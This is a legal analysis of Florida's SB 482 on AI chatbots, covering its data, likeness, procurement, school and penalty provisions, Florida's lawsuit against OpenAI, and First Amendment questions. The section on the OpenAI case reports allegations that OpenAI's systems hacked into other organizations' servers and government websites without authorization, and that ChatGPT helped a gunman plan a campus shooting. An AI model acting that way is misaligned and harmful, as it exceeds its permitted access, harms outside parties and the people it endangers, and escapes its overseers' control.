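Leek offered a partial remedy on the Senate floor. His amendment, the Florida Senate's *Senator Amendment* (2026), permits the sale or disclosure of information "specifically authorized by federal law". The Senate adopted it on 4 March, shortly before passing the bill.

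The amendment would help organizations in fields where federal law sets detailed privacy rules. For example, a hospital that uses AI also counts as an AI technology company, and federal health privacy rules expressly permit it to share a patient's records with a specialist for treatment. The amendment would probably protect that disclosure.

The amendment would do little for the furniture shop. No federal law forbids the shop from giving an address to a courier, but "specifically authorized" appears to require a law that permits the disclosure, and few laws expressly permit something so ordinary. The amendment also omits state law, so a company that handed over records under a Florida court order could not clearly rely on it.

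### What counts as personal information

Neither text defines "personal information". The task force suggested borrowing a definition from Florida's identity fraud law, which covers names and numbers that can identify a specific person, including addresses, bank accounts, fingerprints and medical records. That would make the rule clearer, but it might leave out the most sensitive information a companion app holds, such as a user's description of an affair.

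Florida's 2023 privacy law, the Digital Bill of Rights, uses the more suitable term "personal data", which it defines as any information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identifiable person. That would cover the conversation if the company could connect it with the user.

Conversations are difficult to deidentify. A company can delete a girl's name from a transcript, but her classmates may still recognize her if she mentions her swim team, her sister's illness and the street where she lives. The bill would require companies to take reasonable measures to keep deidentified data from being linked to a person, and to have procedures to prevent its accidental release. Companies could try to reidentify the data only to test their deidentification methods, and would have to bind anyone who received the data to the same rules by contract. Several members of the task force wanted the bill to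 refer to deidentification standards from NIST, the federal standards agency, so that companies would have a method to follow.

The rule also lets a company use identifiable conversations itself. A chatbot company could train its next model on the private things a user told it, or use them to choose which ads to show him, as long as it did not pass them to anyone else. This may matter to many users as much as the sale of their data.

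### The Digital Bill of Rights

The Digital Bill of Rights already contains the same definition of deidentified data and nearly the same duties for companies that hold it. It applies to far fewer companies. According to the Florida Senate's *Definitions* (2024), a company must have more than $1 billion in annual global revenue and meet at least one further test:

- it makes at least half of its revenue from selling online ads;
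- it runs a smart speaker service with a voice assistant; or
- it runs an app store with at least 250,000 apps.

Companies that control a qualifying company, or are controlled by one, also count. The revenue threshold alone would exclude most companion app makers. The law could also exclude a large chatbot company that made most of its money from subscriptions, if it had no smart speaker or app store.

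One part of the 2023 law applies to smaller businesses. Under the Florida Senate's *Requirements for sensitive data* (2025), any for-profit company of any revenue that does business in Florida and collects personal data needs a consumer's consent before selling sensitive data. Sensitive data includes information that reveals a health diagnosis, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, and any personal data from someone the company knows is a child. The company behind a small companion app therefore already needs a user's consent to sell a record of their depression diagnosis.

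| | SB 482's data rule | Digital Bill of Rights | Existing rule on sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who makes or implements AI, or collects data for it | Companies above $1 billion that meet a further test | Any for-profit business that collects personal data in Florida |
| What it restricts | Sale and disclosure | Sale, among other uses | Sale |
| The customer's choice | None | May opt out of sales | Must consent first |
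| Passing an address to a courier | Prohibited, read literally | Allowed | Allowed |

Sharing data with the courier is not a sale under the 2023 law, because the law's definition excludes disclosures made to provide a product that the consumer requested. It also excludes disclosures to a company that processes data on the seller's behalf, information that people have made public themselves, and transfers in a merger. Leek could have solved most of the shop's problems by copying these exceptions into SB 482.

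The 2023 law does not count acceptance of general terms of use as consent, nor agreement that a company obtains through manipulative design. This addresses the objection to a consent exception that people click "agree" without reading. SB 482 could have applied that strict standard to ordinary businesses and kept the complete ban on selling identifiable data only for companion chatbots, where the risk is greatest.

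### Commercial use of AI-made likenesses

Florida law already prohibits anyone from using a person's name, photograph or "other likeness" for a commercial purpose without consent. SB 482 would repeat the prohibition for likenesses made with generative AI. A car dealer, for example, could not advertise with an AI-made video of a retired football player without his consent. If the dealer did, the player could seek a court order to stop the ad and damages that could include a reasonable royalty.

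In *Mind the Gap*, a *University of Miami Law Review* comment, Martinez calls this perhaps the most novel and legally significant part of the bill and argues that it would close a gap that has left people with little recourse. That seems overstated, because an AI-made video of the football player is already a likeness of him in the ordinary sense, so he would have a good claim under existing law. The bill would mainly help by preventing the dealer from arguing that the law covers only real photographs and hand-drawn portraits.

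The rule applies only to trade, advertising and other commercial purposes, so it would not help a teenager whose classmate made a cruel video of her for fun. The bill also does not mention voices, so it is unclear whether an imitation of a singer's voice would count as a likeness. The singer could argue that it does, especially since the bill's definition of generative AI includes audio.

The Senate also narrowed the rule by dropping any mention of government bodies, which the bill as filed had covered. A celebrity whose AI-generated face appeared in a city's tourism campaign would have had a clearer claim under the filed version.

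After a person dies, consent can come from whomever they authorized in writing. If they authorized nobody, the surviving spouse or any one of the surviving children can consent alone. One son could therefore license an AI-made performance by his late mother even if his sisters objected. The protection ends 40 years after death, as it does under existing law.

News organizations have an exception for genuine reports of current public interest, as long as they do not use the likeness for advertising. In February the Senate added a second exception for AI-made likenesses in genuine news reports that include a "clear acknowledgement of speculation" about whether the material is authentic.

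The new wording fits a report on a video that might be fake, but it fits less well when the journalist knows the video is fake, since there is nothing left to speculate about. The mistake may do little damage, because the journalist could normally rely on the older exception. But the new exception does not exclude advertising, so a broadcaster might try to use it for a trailer that promotes its report with an AI-made face.

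### Government contracts

Since 2023, Florida has barred state and local government bodies from certain contracts with companies tied to seven countries: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. That ban applies only if the contract would give the company access to people's identifying information. SB 482 would drop this condition for AI contracts, so a city could not buy a Chinese company's traffic-management AI even if the system handled no identifying information.

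A company would fail the test if one of those governments owned it or held a controlling interest in it, or if it was legally based or had its main place of business in one of those countries. Every AI supplier would have to sign an affidavit, under penalty of perjury, that none of these conditions applied to it. The requirement would cover AI included in another product or offered as an option. Because much office software now has AI features, clerks would need an affidavit for many routine purchases.

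The test applies to the seller, not the technology, so an American company could truthfully sign the affidavit and sell a county a product built on a Chinese model such as DeepSeek. A county employee could also download a free Chinese model without the county buying anything. DeSantis's proposed ban on use would have covered both cases, but agencies would have had to find out which model each product contains.

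The wording on renewals may also be too broad. Read literally, it bars government bodies from renewing any contract with a company that has the forbidden ties, even a contract unrelated to AI, such as one for elevator repairs. Senate staff described it as covering only AI contracts, which is surely what the drafters meant, but the renewal sentence needed the words "for artificial intelligence" to say so.

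### AI tools in schools

The February rewrite's rules for school AI tools would apply to private schools as well as public ones. Fewer than a quarter of Florida's public school districts explicitly mentioned AI in their student conduct codes, according to a University of Florida analysis cited in the Miami Herald's *DeSantis’ push for ‘AI Bill of Rights’ reaches Florida’s K-12 schools* (2026), and those that did dealt mainly with cheating.

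Before giving a student a login to an AI tool, a school would have to tell the parents what the tool is, what it is for, how students will use it, how to opt out and how to see the child's account. If parents opted out, a public school would have to offer an equivalent activity without penalizing the child. Private schools would not have to offer one. A teacher who used AI only to grade papers would not need to notify anyone, because the rules cover tools that students use.

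Senator Erin Grall, a Vero Beach Republican, wanted stricter rules. She told the Appropriations Committee that it "blows my mind" that a state-funded program would let AI interact with the youngest children. On the floor she proposed to ban the tools before sixth grade and to require a parent's permission after that. Leek replaced her amendment with his own, and the Florida Senate adopted it. His version keeps the opt-out and restricts the tools before sixth grade, with exceptions for:

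- use that school staff direct and supervise;
- translation and similar support for students learning English; and
- accommodations for students with disabilities.

Grall and Don Gaetz cast the only two votes against the bill, WUSF (2026) reported.

Leek's exceptions for language and disability address a serious weakness in Grall's amendment, which had no exceptions and could have taken a speech tool from a child who needed it. But his first exception is broad enough to cover most classroom use, since a teacher normally directs and supervises what young children do. The restriction would mainly stop schools from giving a seven-year-old a login to use alone.

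Whether parents must opt in or opt out matters most when they never answer, because their children would use the tool under Leek's rule but not under Grall's. An opt-out suits a supervised math exercise, where a lost form should not leave a child doing separate work. Requiring permission would suit a tool that holds long, open-ended conversations better, but neither senator's text distinguishes between these kinds of tools.

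Parents could see less of a school account than of a companion chatbot account. The company that runs the tool could either give them a read-only login or provide the information within 30 days of a written request. It would not have to create or keep transcripts that it doesn't normally store. A parent who requested a record of a worrying conversation might wait a month, then learn that the company had not saved it.

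## Enforcing the duties and setting penalties

Suppose a companion app has given accounts to 1,000 Florida children who entered their real ages, and never asked a parent for consent. One mother finds out and complains to the Department of Legal Affairs. Under the text that the Florida Senate passed, the case could go through six steps:

1. The department decides whether the complaint gives it reason to believe that the company is breaking the law. It could also open an inquiry without a complaint.
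2. It subpoenas witnesses and records, such as the company's sign-up data. The company has at least five working days to ask a court to change or cancel the subpoena.
3. It notifies the company in writing of the alleged violation.
4. It may allow a cure period of 45 days. If the company corrects the violation to the department's satisfaction, the department cannot sue over it.
5. Otherwise, it can sue the company under FDUTPA.
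6. If the department wins, it can collect up to $50,000 per violation, plus attorney fees and court costs.

The bill does not clearly require the department to send a notice before it sues, but a cure period can only follow one.

FDUTPA already lets the department take sworn testimony and subpoena evidence, so the bill would add little to its investigative powers. Anyone who hid or destroyed records to obstruct an investigation would owe up to $5,000 a week, or about $260,000 a year. A company might rather pay that than hand over proof of 1,000 violations. The department could also seek a court order to compel compliance, which would be harder to ignore than the fine.

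A court could order an executive to testify despite a valid claim of self-incrimination, but prosecutors could not use the testimony, or evidence derived from it, against that executive. An attorney general seeking both civil penalties and criminal charges would need to choose carefully whom to question.

### When a company must be at fault

The department could penalize a company under the minors' section only if the violation was "knowing or reckless", but the notice and data rules have no such condition.

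| | Minors' accounts | Chatbot notices | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault required | Knowing or reckless | None | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $50,000 per violation | $50,000 per violation | $50,000 per violation |
| Punitive damages | For a consistent pattern | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Lawsuit by the user | Yes, for up to $10,000 | No | No |
| Cure period | Optional, with an exception | Optional | Optional |

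The bill applies a fault requirement to the whole minors' section. This makes sense for the consent rule, because a company cannot always know that a user is a child, but less so for the hourly break reminder, since the company controls whether it appears. If a software update disabled all the notices on a companion app, the company could face penalties for failing to tell adults that they were talking to a machine, but perhaps none for failing to remind children to take a break.

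The lack of a fault requirement is most troubling in the data rule. Under a literal reading, a furniture shop would break that rule by giving a customer's address to a courier. The notice and data sections also set aside FDUTPA's exemptions, which normally cover banks and insurers, so a bank's public help bot would need the hourly notice.

### What 1,000 accounts could cost

The maximum penalty for the companion app depends on what counts as one violation, which the bill does not define. The table compares the bill with FDUTPA's ordinary maximum of $10,000 per willful violation.

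| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum under SB 482 | Ordinary FDUTPA maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The company's practice as a whole | 1 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Each child's account | 1,000 | $50 million | $10 million |
| Each account on each of 30 days | 30,000 | $1.5 billion | $300 million |

Counting each account as one violation is the most natural reading, because the duty is to keep "a minor" from having an account without consent. But the company must prevent a child from "becoming or being" an account holder, and the state could argue from the word "being" that the violation continues every day.

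These are maximums, and a court could order much less, though the uncertainty would still affect settlements. A company could treat a $50,000 penalty as a business expense, but the possibility of owing $1.5 billion would give it a reason to settle even a weak case.

A court could add punitive damages if the company's failure was part of a "consistent pattern of knowing or reckless conduct". The bill sets no amount for these damages. It is unclear whether 1,000 accounts opened under one policy would count as a pattern or as the result of a single decision.

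The counting problem also affects small businesses. If each customer counted as a separate violation, a shop whose help bot failed to show the notice to 200 customers in one day would face a maximum penalty of $10 million. The Senate could have avoided this by writing the bill to count consent violations per child and notice violations per day, regardless of how many people used the bot.

SB 482 has the same $50,000 penalty, punitive damages and $10,000 limit for minors as Florida's 2024 social media law, according to Florida Senate staff. That law's high penalties did not guarantee quick enforcement. In August 2025 a federal judge refused Attorney General James Uthmeier's request for a temporary injunction against Snapchat, finding the law likely unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). That November, an appeals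 court in a related case allowed the state to enforce the law while its appeal continued.

### Who can sue

Consumers can ordinarily sue under FDUTPA in some circumstances, and state attorneys, who are local prosecutors, can enforce it in their own areas. SB 482 would allow only the department to enforce the bill under FDUTPA, but minors would have a separate right to sue over knowing or reckless violations of the section on minors.

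Each child could recover up to $10,000 in damages, plus attorney fees and court costs. If all 1,000 children in the example sued and received the maximum, the company would owe them $10 million in damages. If the company corrected the violation during a cure period, the department could not sue, but the children still could.

The deadline for suing is one year after "the complainant" knew, or reasonably should have known, of the violation. It is unclear whether the complainant is the child or the parent who sues on the child's behalf. A child who signs up without a parent's consent knows that from the first day, so the company could argue that the year began then, even if the parent found the account two years later. Because the right belongs to a "minor account holder", the company could also argue that the child loses it at 18.

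A $10,000 payment is small for a serious injury to a child. But the minors' section does not rule out other legal remedies, so families could still bring claims like those in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

An advantage of leaving most enforcement to the state is that the attorney general can overlook a harmless mistake, whereas a private lawyer might bring a large class action over a missing pop-up. That matters especially for the data rule, which covers so many ordinary transactions. The disadvantage is that adults would depend on one elected official's priorities. California avoids this by letting injured adults sue under its companion chatbot law too.

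Private lawsuits are appropriate when a duty is clear and breaking it can seriously hurt someone, so it is reasonable to allow them for children's accounts and not for the data rule as written. But SB 482 would permit these lawsuits only on behalf of the child. A mother who asked for self-harm alerts and never received one would have no claim of her own under the bill.

### Time to correct a violation

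The bill as filed had no cure period. The Appropriations Committee added one in February and let the department decide when to offer it. The department could consider the number and frequency of violations, the likelihood of injury to the public, and people's safety.

A cure period works well for a notice that fails to appear on a new type of phone, but badly when a chatbot has sent sexual messages to a 12-year-old, because repairing the filter does not undo the conversation. The department's discretion lets it treat these cases differently.

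Even without a formal cure period, the department could choose not to sue a company that corrected its mistake. With one, the company knows that a satisfactory correction will end the state's case, so it has a reason to admit the problem and fix it quickly. But a company could also ignore the law until the department contacted it, then comply and pay the state nothing for the earlier months. To discourage this, the department could send a "letter of guidance" stating that the company would get no cure period for future violations, but the bill does not require it to.

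The bill denies a cure period to companies that willfully or knowingly disregarded a child's age. A company that recklessly disregarded it could still get a cure period, although recklessness is enough for a penalty.

The 45-day cure period also conflicts with the 90 days account holders would have to dispute a closure. If the app in the example had to close its 1,000 accounts, it could suspend them or get the parents' consent within the 45 days, but the bill does not specify whether suspension would count as a cure.

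All three enforcement sections let an accused company offer evidence that it follows NIST's "AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001", as though the second name were part of the first. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance, while ISO 42001 is a separate international standard for how organizations manage AI. A company that follows only one cannot tell whether that is enough. Putting "or" between the names would have solved the problem. It is a minor problem because the department only has to consider the evidence and need not accept it as a defense.

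### The department's staff

The department asked for $987,062 to enforce the bill, according to Florida Senate staff. The money would pay for four more attorneys and two more financial investigators, at an average of about $165,000 per position. They would screen complaints, investigate companies, write rules and take cases to court.

The team seems small for a law that covers almost every public chatbot in Florida and any business that uses AI. If the request covers one year, twenty maximum penalties would exceed the team's annual cost, but FDUTPA penalties go into the state's general revenue, so winning cases would not automatically pay for more staff. No one on the team has a title that suggests technical expertise, though its investigators would have to examine age-prediction systems and chatbot filters. The department could hire outside experts at extra cost.

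The state's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how much work one case can take. Uthmeier, five other lawyers from his office and three from the private firm Keller Postman are on the case, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026).

### The case against OpenAI

Uthmeier announced an investigation into OpenAI on 9 April 2026, less than a month after SB 482 died in the House. He accused the company in a post of activities that had "hurt kids" and "facilitated" a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). State prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in spring 2026 after reading the alleged gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier still had an investigation under way on 8 September (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies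 abetting crimes in Florida*).

On 1 June the state also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The ten counts include gross negligence, public nuisance, strict liability and several violations of FDUTPA. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman operate his weapon, find the busiest parts of campus and work out how many people he would have to kill to become notorious. The complaint also cites the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had used ChatGPT.

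The consumer protection claims rest largely on how OpenAI presented its product. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of assuring users that ChatGPT was safe while suppressing internal warnings. It also alleges that ChatGPT collects children's data without meaningful parental oversight. OpenAI told Law360 that it had added protections for minors, including age prediction and tools for parents. Those changes may reduce future harm, but they do not address the claim that OpenAI misled people earlier.

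After the case spent part of the summer in federal court, a federal judge sent it back to state court in September. The judge ruled that the federal court had no jurisdiction over the state consumer protection claims, even though they relied on a violation of federal law. The judge also found that "complete preemption", which lets federal courts take over certain state claims, did not apply, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling did not decide the allegations.

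On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Sutton's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Uthmeier's request cites incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked into other organizations' servers and entered government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge. The request was still pending at the end of September.

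The injunction would go further than SB 482, which would let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent and would not regulate model development. The request concerning minors is closer to the original lawsuit, much of which is about children. Uthmeier may find it harder to explain why a Florida consumer protection case should decide how OpenAI builds its next model, even though the hacking incidents are serious.

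The lawsuit weakens the argument that Florida needed SB 482 before it could act. Existing law lets the state seek damages, penalties and court orders. The bill would have made some cases easier, because a company that knowingly gave a child an account without consent would have committed an unfair or deceptive practice by definition. It would have helped less against OpenAI, because ChatGPT may not be a companion chatbot under the Senate's later definition and the bill has no rule against helping someone plan a shooting.

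Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, expects the lawsuit to matter even if Florida loses. His *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) describes it as a likely "playbook" for people suing chatbot companies and a guide to problems lawmakers might address. Private plaintiffs are already suing, including the widow of a man killed at FSU. She argues in her federal suit against OpenAI that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

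### The proposal for criminal penalties

On 8 September Uthmeier proposed a law that would punish corporations whose chatbots take part in crimes. The penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims and monitorship, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Under a monitorship, an outsider typically checks whether a company is making the changes it was told to make. Espy (2026) reported in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* that Uthmeier argues companies must answer for how they design and control their technology.

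The main difficulty is deciding when the company is guilty. Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, and a chatbot may help a criminal in a conversation that no employee sees. Lawmakers could punish the company regardless of what it knew, but then even a careful company might commit a crime if its chatbot helped a criminal in one of millions of conversations. A better rule would require proof that the company knew of a specific danger, or recklessly ignored it, and failed to take reasonable precautions. SB 482 already uses a similar "knowing or reckless" test for minors' accounts.

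Payments to victims would fill a gap in SB 482. The only payment the bill specifies for an injured person is the $10,000 for a minor account holder, and the families of people shot by a chatbot user would get nothing from that provision. A monitor could also be more useful than a fine against a company as rich as OpenAI, if the monitor had the expertise to test the company's safety systems and the authority to see the results.

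## Defending the law under the First Amendment

Companies could have challenged SB 482 in federal court as soon as it became law, without waiting for Florida's attorney general to sue them. Their main argument would probably have been that it violated the First Amendment, which bars states as well as Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". Trade groups brought a similar challenge to Florida's 2024 social media law, from which SB 482 borrows much of its structure. They won in the trial court in 2025 but lost on appeal in October 2026.

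No court appears to have decided a First Amendment challenge to a state companion chatbot law yet, so the social media cases are the closest guide.

### The questions a court would ask

Judge Branch (2025), in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, set out the three steps that federal judges in Florida follow:

1. Does the law restrict speech, or single out people engaged in it? If not, the First Amendment is no obstacle.
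2. Does the law depend on content? It does if it applies to speech because of the topic or message, or if the state cannot justify it without referring to what the speech says.
3. Does the law pass the test that matches the answer?

A law that regulates speech based on its content normally faces strict scrutiny. Judges presume it is unconstitutional, and the state must prove that it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

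For example, a city's ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. would face intermediate scrutiny, but a ban on loudspeakers only for political speeches would face strict scrutiny. States often win under intermediate scrutiny but seldom under strict scrutiny, so much of the argument over SB 482 would be about which test applies.

### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Florida could try to defeat a challenge at the first step by arguing that a chatbot's replies are not speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that they were. She found that the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech. The decision would not bind other judges, and the settlement ended the case before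 an appeals court could review it.

Companies have a good answer in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas, as books do. A teenager who asks a chatbot about religion also receives ideas, whether or not a person wrote the reply. Florida could respond that nobody at the company chose or saw that reply.

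A California judge accepted a related argument in August 2026. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge described personalized feeds for minors as a "mirror" of users' interests, not free speech. The comparison suits chatbots less well because a chatbot writes new sentences instead of selecting existing posts as a feed does, though a companion chatbot that agrees with everything its user says comes closer to a mirror.

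In the nearest ruling on AI output, Elon Musk's xAI failed to block Minnesota's ban on image "nudification" technology because the judge found that the balance of harms strongly favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The ruling is of limited help to Florida because a ban on making sexualized images of people is easier to justify than a limit on conversation.

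Even if a court decided that a chatbot's output is not speech, its users' messages would still be speech. A 15-year-old who cannot open an account cannot send messages to the chatbot or, on some platforms, to other people. Florida argued that its social media law only regulated contracts with children, but Branch rejected that argument because the law controlled who could speak on the platforms. SB 482 also provides that letting a minor use a platform creates a contract, but that wording would probably not exempt the law from First Amendment review.

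### The case over Florida's 2024 social media law

The 2024 law, known as HB 3, bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain social media platforms and requires a parent's consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which also opposed SB 482, sued in October 2024 together with NetChoice, another technology trade group. Their members run Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat.

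Judge Mark Walker in Tallahassee first ruled that the groups had not shown they were entitled to sue. They amended their complaint, and in June 2025 he granted a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while a case continues. In his opinion, quoted in MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*, he wrote that young people are not "mere people-in-waiting or extensions of their parents".

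The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, suspended the injunction that November in a 2–1 decision (Calvert, 2026, *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media*). Branch wrote for the majority that HB 3 burdened speech but was probably content-neutral, because its coverage depends on features such as infinite scrolling, auto-play video and push notifications, regardless of what the posts are about. The trade groups argued that the law singled out "social" subject matter, but the majority agreed with Walker that social speech can concern any topic.

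The groups also complained that HB 3 left out Disney+ and Hulu, which they said had similar features. The majority answered that a legislature may address one part of a problem at a time. In a dissent reported by CBS News, Judge Robin Rosenbaum called the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face" and objected that platforms would have to demand identifying information from everyone, including adults.

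On 14 October 2026 an Eleventh Circuit panel overturned the injunction 3–0. The judges found that HB 3 would probably survive a full challenge because it "doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary" to protect minors from social media addiction, according to the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026). They also noted that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected", as quoted in MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). That matters because a law affecting only platforms with one political leaning would look like an attempt to suppress their views.

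The same court also rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law that month, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). The law requires platforms to check all users' ages and to get a parent's permission before anyone under 16 opens an account, according to MediaPost's *Court Lifts Block On Georgia Parental Consent Law* (2026).

Florida can now enforce HB 3, but the case returns to the federal court in Tallahassee. NetChoice said it was considering its options. The groups had also claimed that HB 3 was too vague and that federal law displaced it, but they did not ask for the injunction on those grounds.

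### Whether the consent rule would survive

The October ruling helps anyone defending SB 482, because a federal challenge in Florida would go to the same appeals court. But the two laws differ in important ways.

| | HB 3 (2024) | SB 482 as passed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Ages affected | Banned under 14, parent's consent at 14 and 15 | Parent's consent under 18 |
| Heavy use required | Yes: at least 10% of daily users under 16 average two hours a day or more | No |
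| Features that trigger the law | Content-selecting algorithms and at least one addictive feature | Memory, unprompted emotional questions and a continuing personalized dialogue |
| Exclusions that depend on topic | None | Yes, for video game and theme park chatbots |

Florida would argue that SB 482, like HB 3, regulates features. A chatbot can remember its users and keep a conversation going on any subject, and "social needs" is not a topic, just as "social speech" was not one in HB 3. SB 482's consent rule is also milder in one respect, because a parent can let a child of any age have an account, while HB 3 bans accounts for younger children outright.

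A company's best reply is to point to the bill's exclusions. A video game character can lose its exemption by discussing mental health or self-harm, so the law would apply because of the topic discussed, which is the first definition of a content-based law. The February requirement that a companion ask "emotion-based questions" has a similar problem, because someone has to read a question to know whether it is about emotions.

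The legislators' reasons for the bill could also make it harder to defend. Branch found no evidence that Florida's legislators had passed HB 3 because they disliked what people were saying on social media. A company challenging SB 482 could quote Senator Smith's concern at the January hearing about sexually explicit and abusive chatbots as evidence that legislators objected to what chatbots say. Infinite scrolling can keep a child on an app whatever the posts contain, but much of the harm that Megan Garcia described came from a chatbot's words.

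The exemption for large theme parks also raises the question of whether the bill favors some speakers over others. In a brief supporting HB 3, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) argued on behalf of a group of states that the law did not improperly distinguish between speakers. That would be harder to argue for SB 482, because its exemption depends on a park's size.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, *Brown* would be a serious obstacle for Florida. California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, though parents could still buy the games for them. The Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2, finding that the state's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. The research on companion chatbots has the same weakness, so Florida would struggle to prove that companions generally harm minors, or that a consent rule for every 17-year-old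 is the least restrictive remedy.

Florida Senate staff warned of this risk before the January vote. They quoted *Brown*'s statement that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". They also cited rulings that a state's power to enforce parents' prohibitions does not let it require parental consent before children hear or say anything. One of those rulings favored optional parental filters over age checks for everyone.

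The staff's warning was sound but incomplete. Most of it concerned age verification, which SB 482 does not require, and the staff did not discuss the chatbot notices or whether a chatbot's output is speech. Part of the warning has also become less persuasive, because the staff relied on a 2024 decision against Ohio's social media law, and in June 2026 the federal appeals court for Ohio ruled for the state. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis criticize that ruling for relying on one-sided stories of harm.

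The lack of an age check could help Florida in court. Adults could use a companion without showing identification, so Rosenbaum's objection to HB 3 would be weaker. But a company could argue that a rule children can avoid by entering a false birth date does little to protect them, and so cannot justify much of a burden on speech.

The consent rule would probably survive intermediate scrutiny in the Eleventh Circuit but fail strict scrutiny. The Senate could have improved the rule's chances by removing the topics from the exclusions and replacing "emotion-based questions" with features that don't depend on what the chatbot says, such as messages sent to bring an inactive user back. Some companies might then have labeled their companion apps as games to escape the law, but the Senate could have limited the rule to the products that matter most by covering only those that minors use heavily,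 as HB 3 does.

### Whether the state can require notices

The First Amendment also limits a state's power to make companies say things. Martinez, the student who praised the bill's likeness rule, notes that SB 482 raises unresolved questions about compelled speech. Courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose facts about its own product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, a state can generally require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome.

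A notice that no human is replying fits that description well. It is true, it concerns the company's own product, and SB 482 lets the company choose the wording. The notice at the start of a conversation is therefore one of the bill's easiest provisions to defend, at least where a user could mistake the bot for a person.

Telling a child to take a break is closer to giving an opinion. In November 2025 a federal court temporarily blocked a Colorado law requiring social media platforms to show users warnings, according to NetChoice (2025), which brought the case. A year later the group sued over New York's mental health warning labels. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accuses the state of forcing websites to be its mouthpieces. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that the complaint relies on the Colorado ruling.

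Florida could answer that "take a break" is mild advice to children and makes no disputed claim about mental health. That makes the reminder easier to defend than Colorado's warnings. But the state would have to justify both the reminder and its hourly interval without good evidence that either works.

Hourly notices to adults are harder to defend, especially when they interrupt creative work. If an adult played an interactive murder mystery for an evening, the chatbot would have to interrupt the story every hour to disclose that it is not human, unless a permanent label satisfied the bill. California's reasonable-person test would have avoided much of this problem.

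### The duty to block sexual material

The duty to keep sexual material from minors has the firmest legal basis of the bill's three main requirements, even though it depends on content. Since 1968, the Supreme Court has let states restrict minors' access to such material even when adults have a right to see it. SB 482's three-part definition of "material harmful to minors" follows that line of cases.

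*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) strengthens Florida's position. Texas required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors had no right to the material and that the burden on adults was incidental. SB 482 would burden adults less because its duty applies only to minors' accounts and requires only "reasonable measures".

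*Paxton* would help much less with the consent rule, because the decision did not approve age limits in general. The Texas law blocked material that the state could already keep from children, while SB 482 would also require a parent's permission for conversations about history, football and poetry.

Companies could still object that filters make mistakes. To avoid penalties, a cautious company might block all talk of sex, including a 16-year-old's questions about contraception. The narrow definition and the "reasonable measures" standard reduce that risk. Arkansas wrote its law more broadly, and in December 2025 a federal judge blocked its ban on platform features that companies know can have harmful effects, finding that the ban covered too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

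The ban on "encouraging" minors to do what harmful material depicts is the weaker part of Florida's duty. A chatbot might encourage a 17-year-old to have sex with her boyfriend without saying anything explicit. Such speech may not meet the three-part test, so a court could find that minors have a right to receive it. Florida would then need a different justification for restricting it.

### What would remain if a court blocked the consent rule

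Judges can block one part of a law and leave the rest. In June 2026, a federal judge in Nebraska blocked that state's age checks and parental consent rule for social media but let stand a dashboard through which parents can monitor a minor's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The ruling is an encouraging sign for defending the transcripts and other controls in SB 482.

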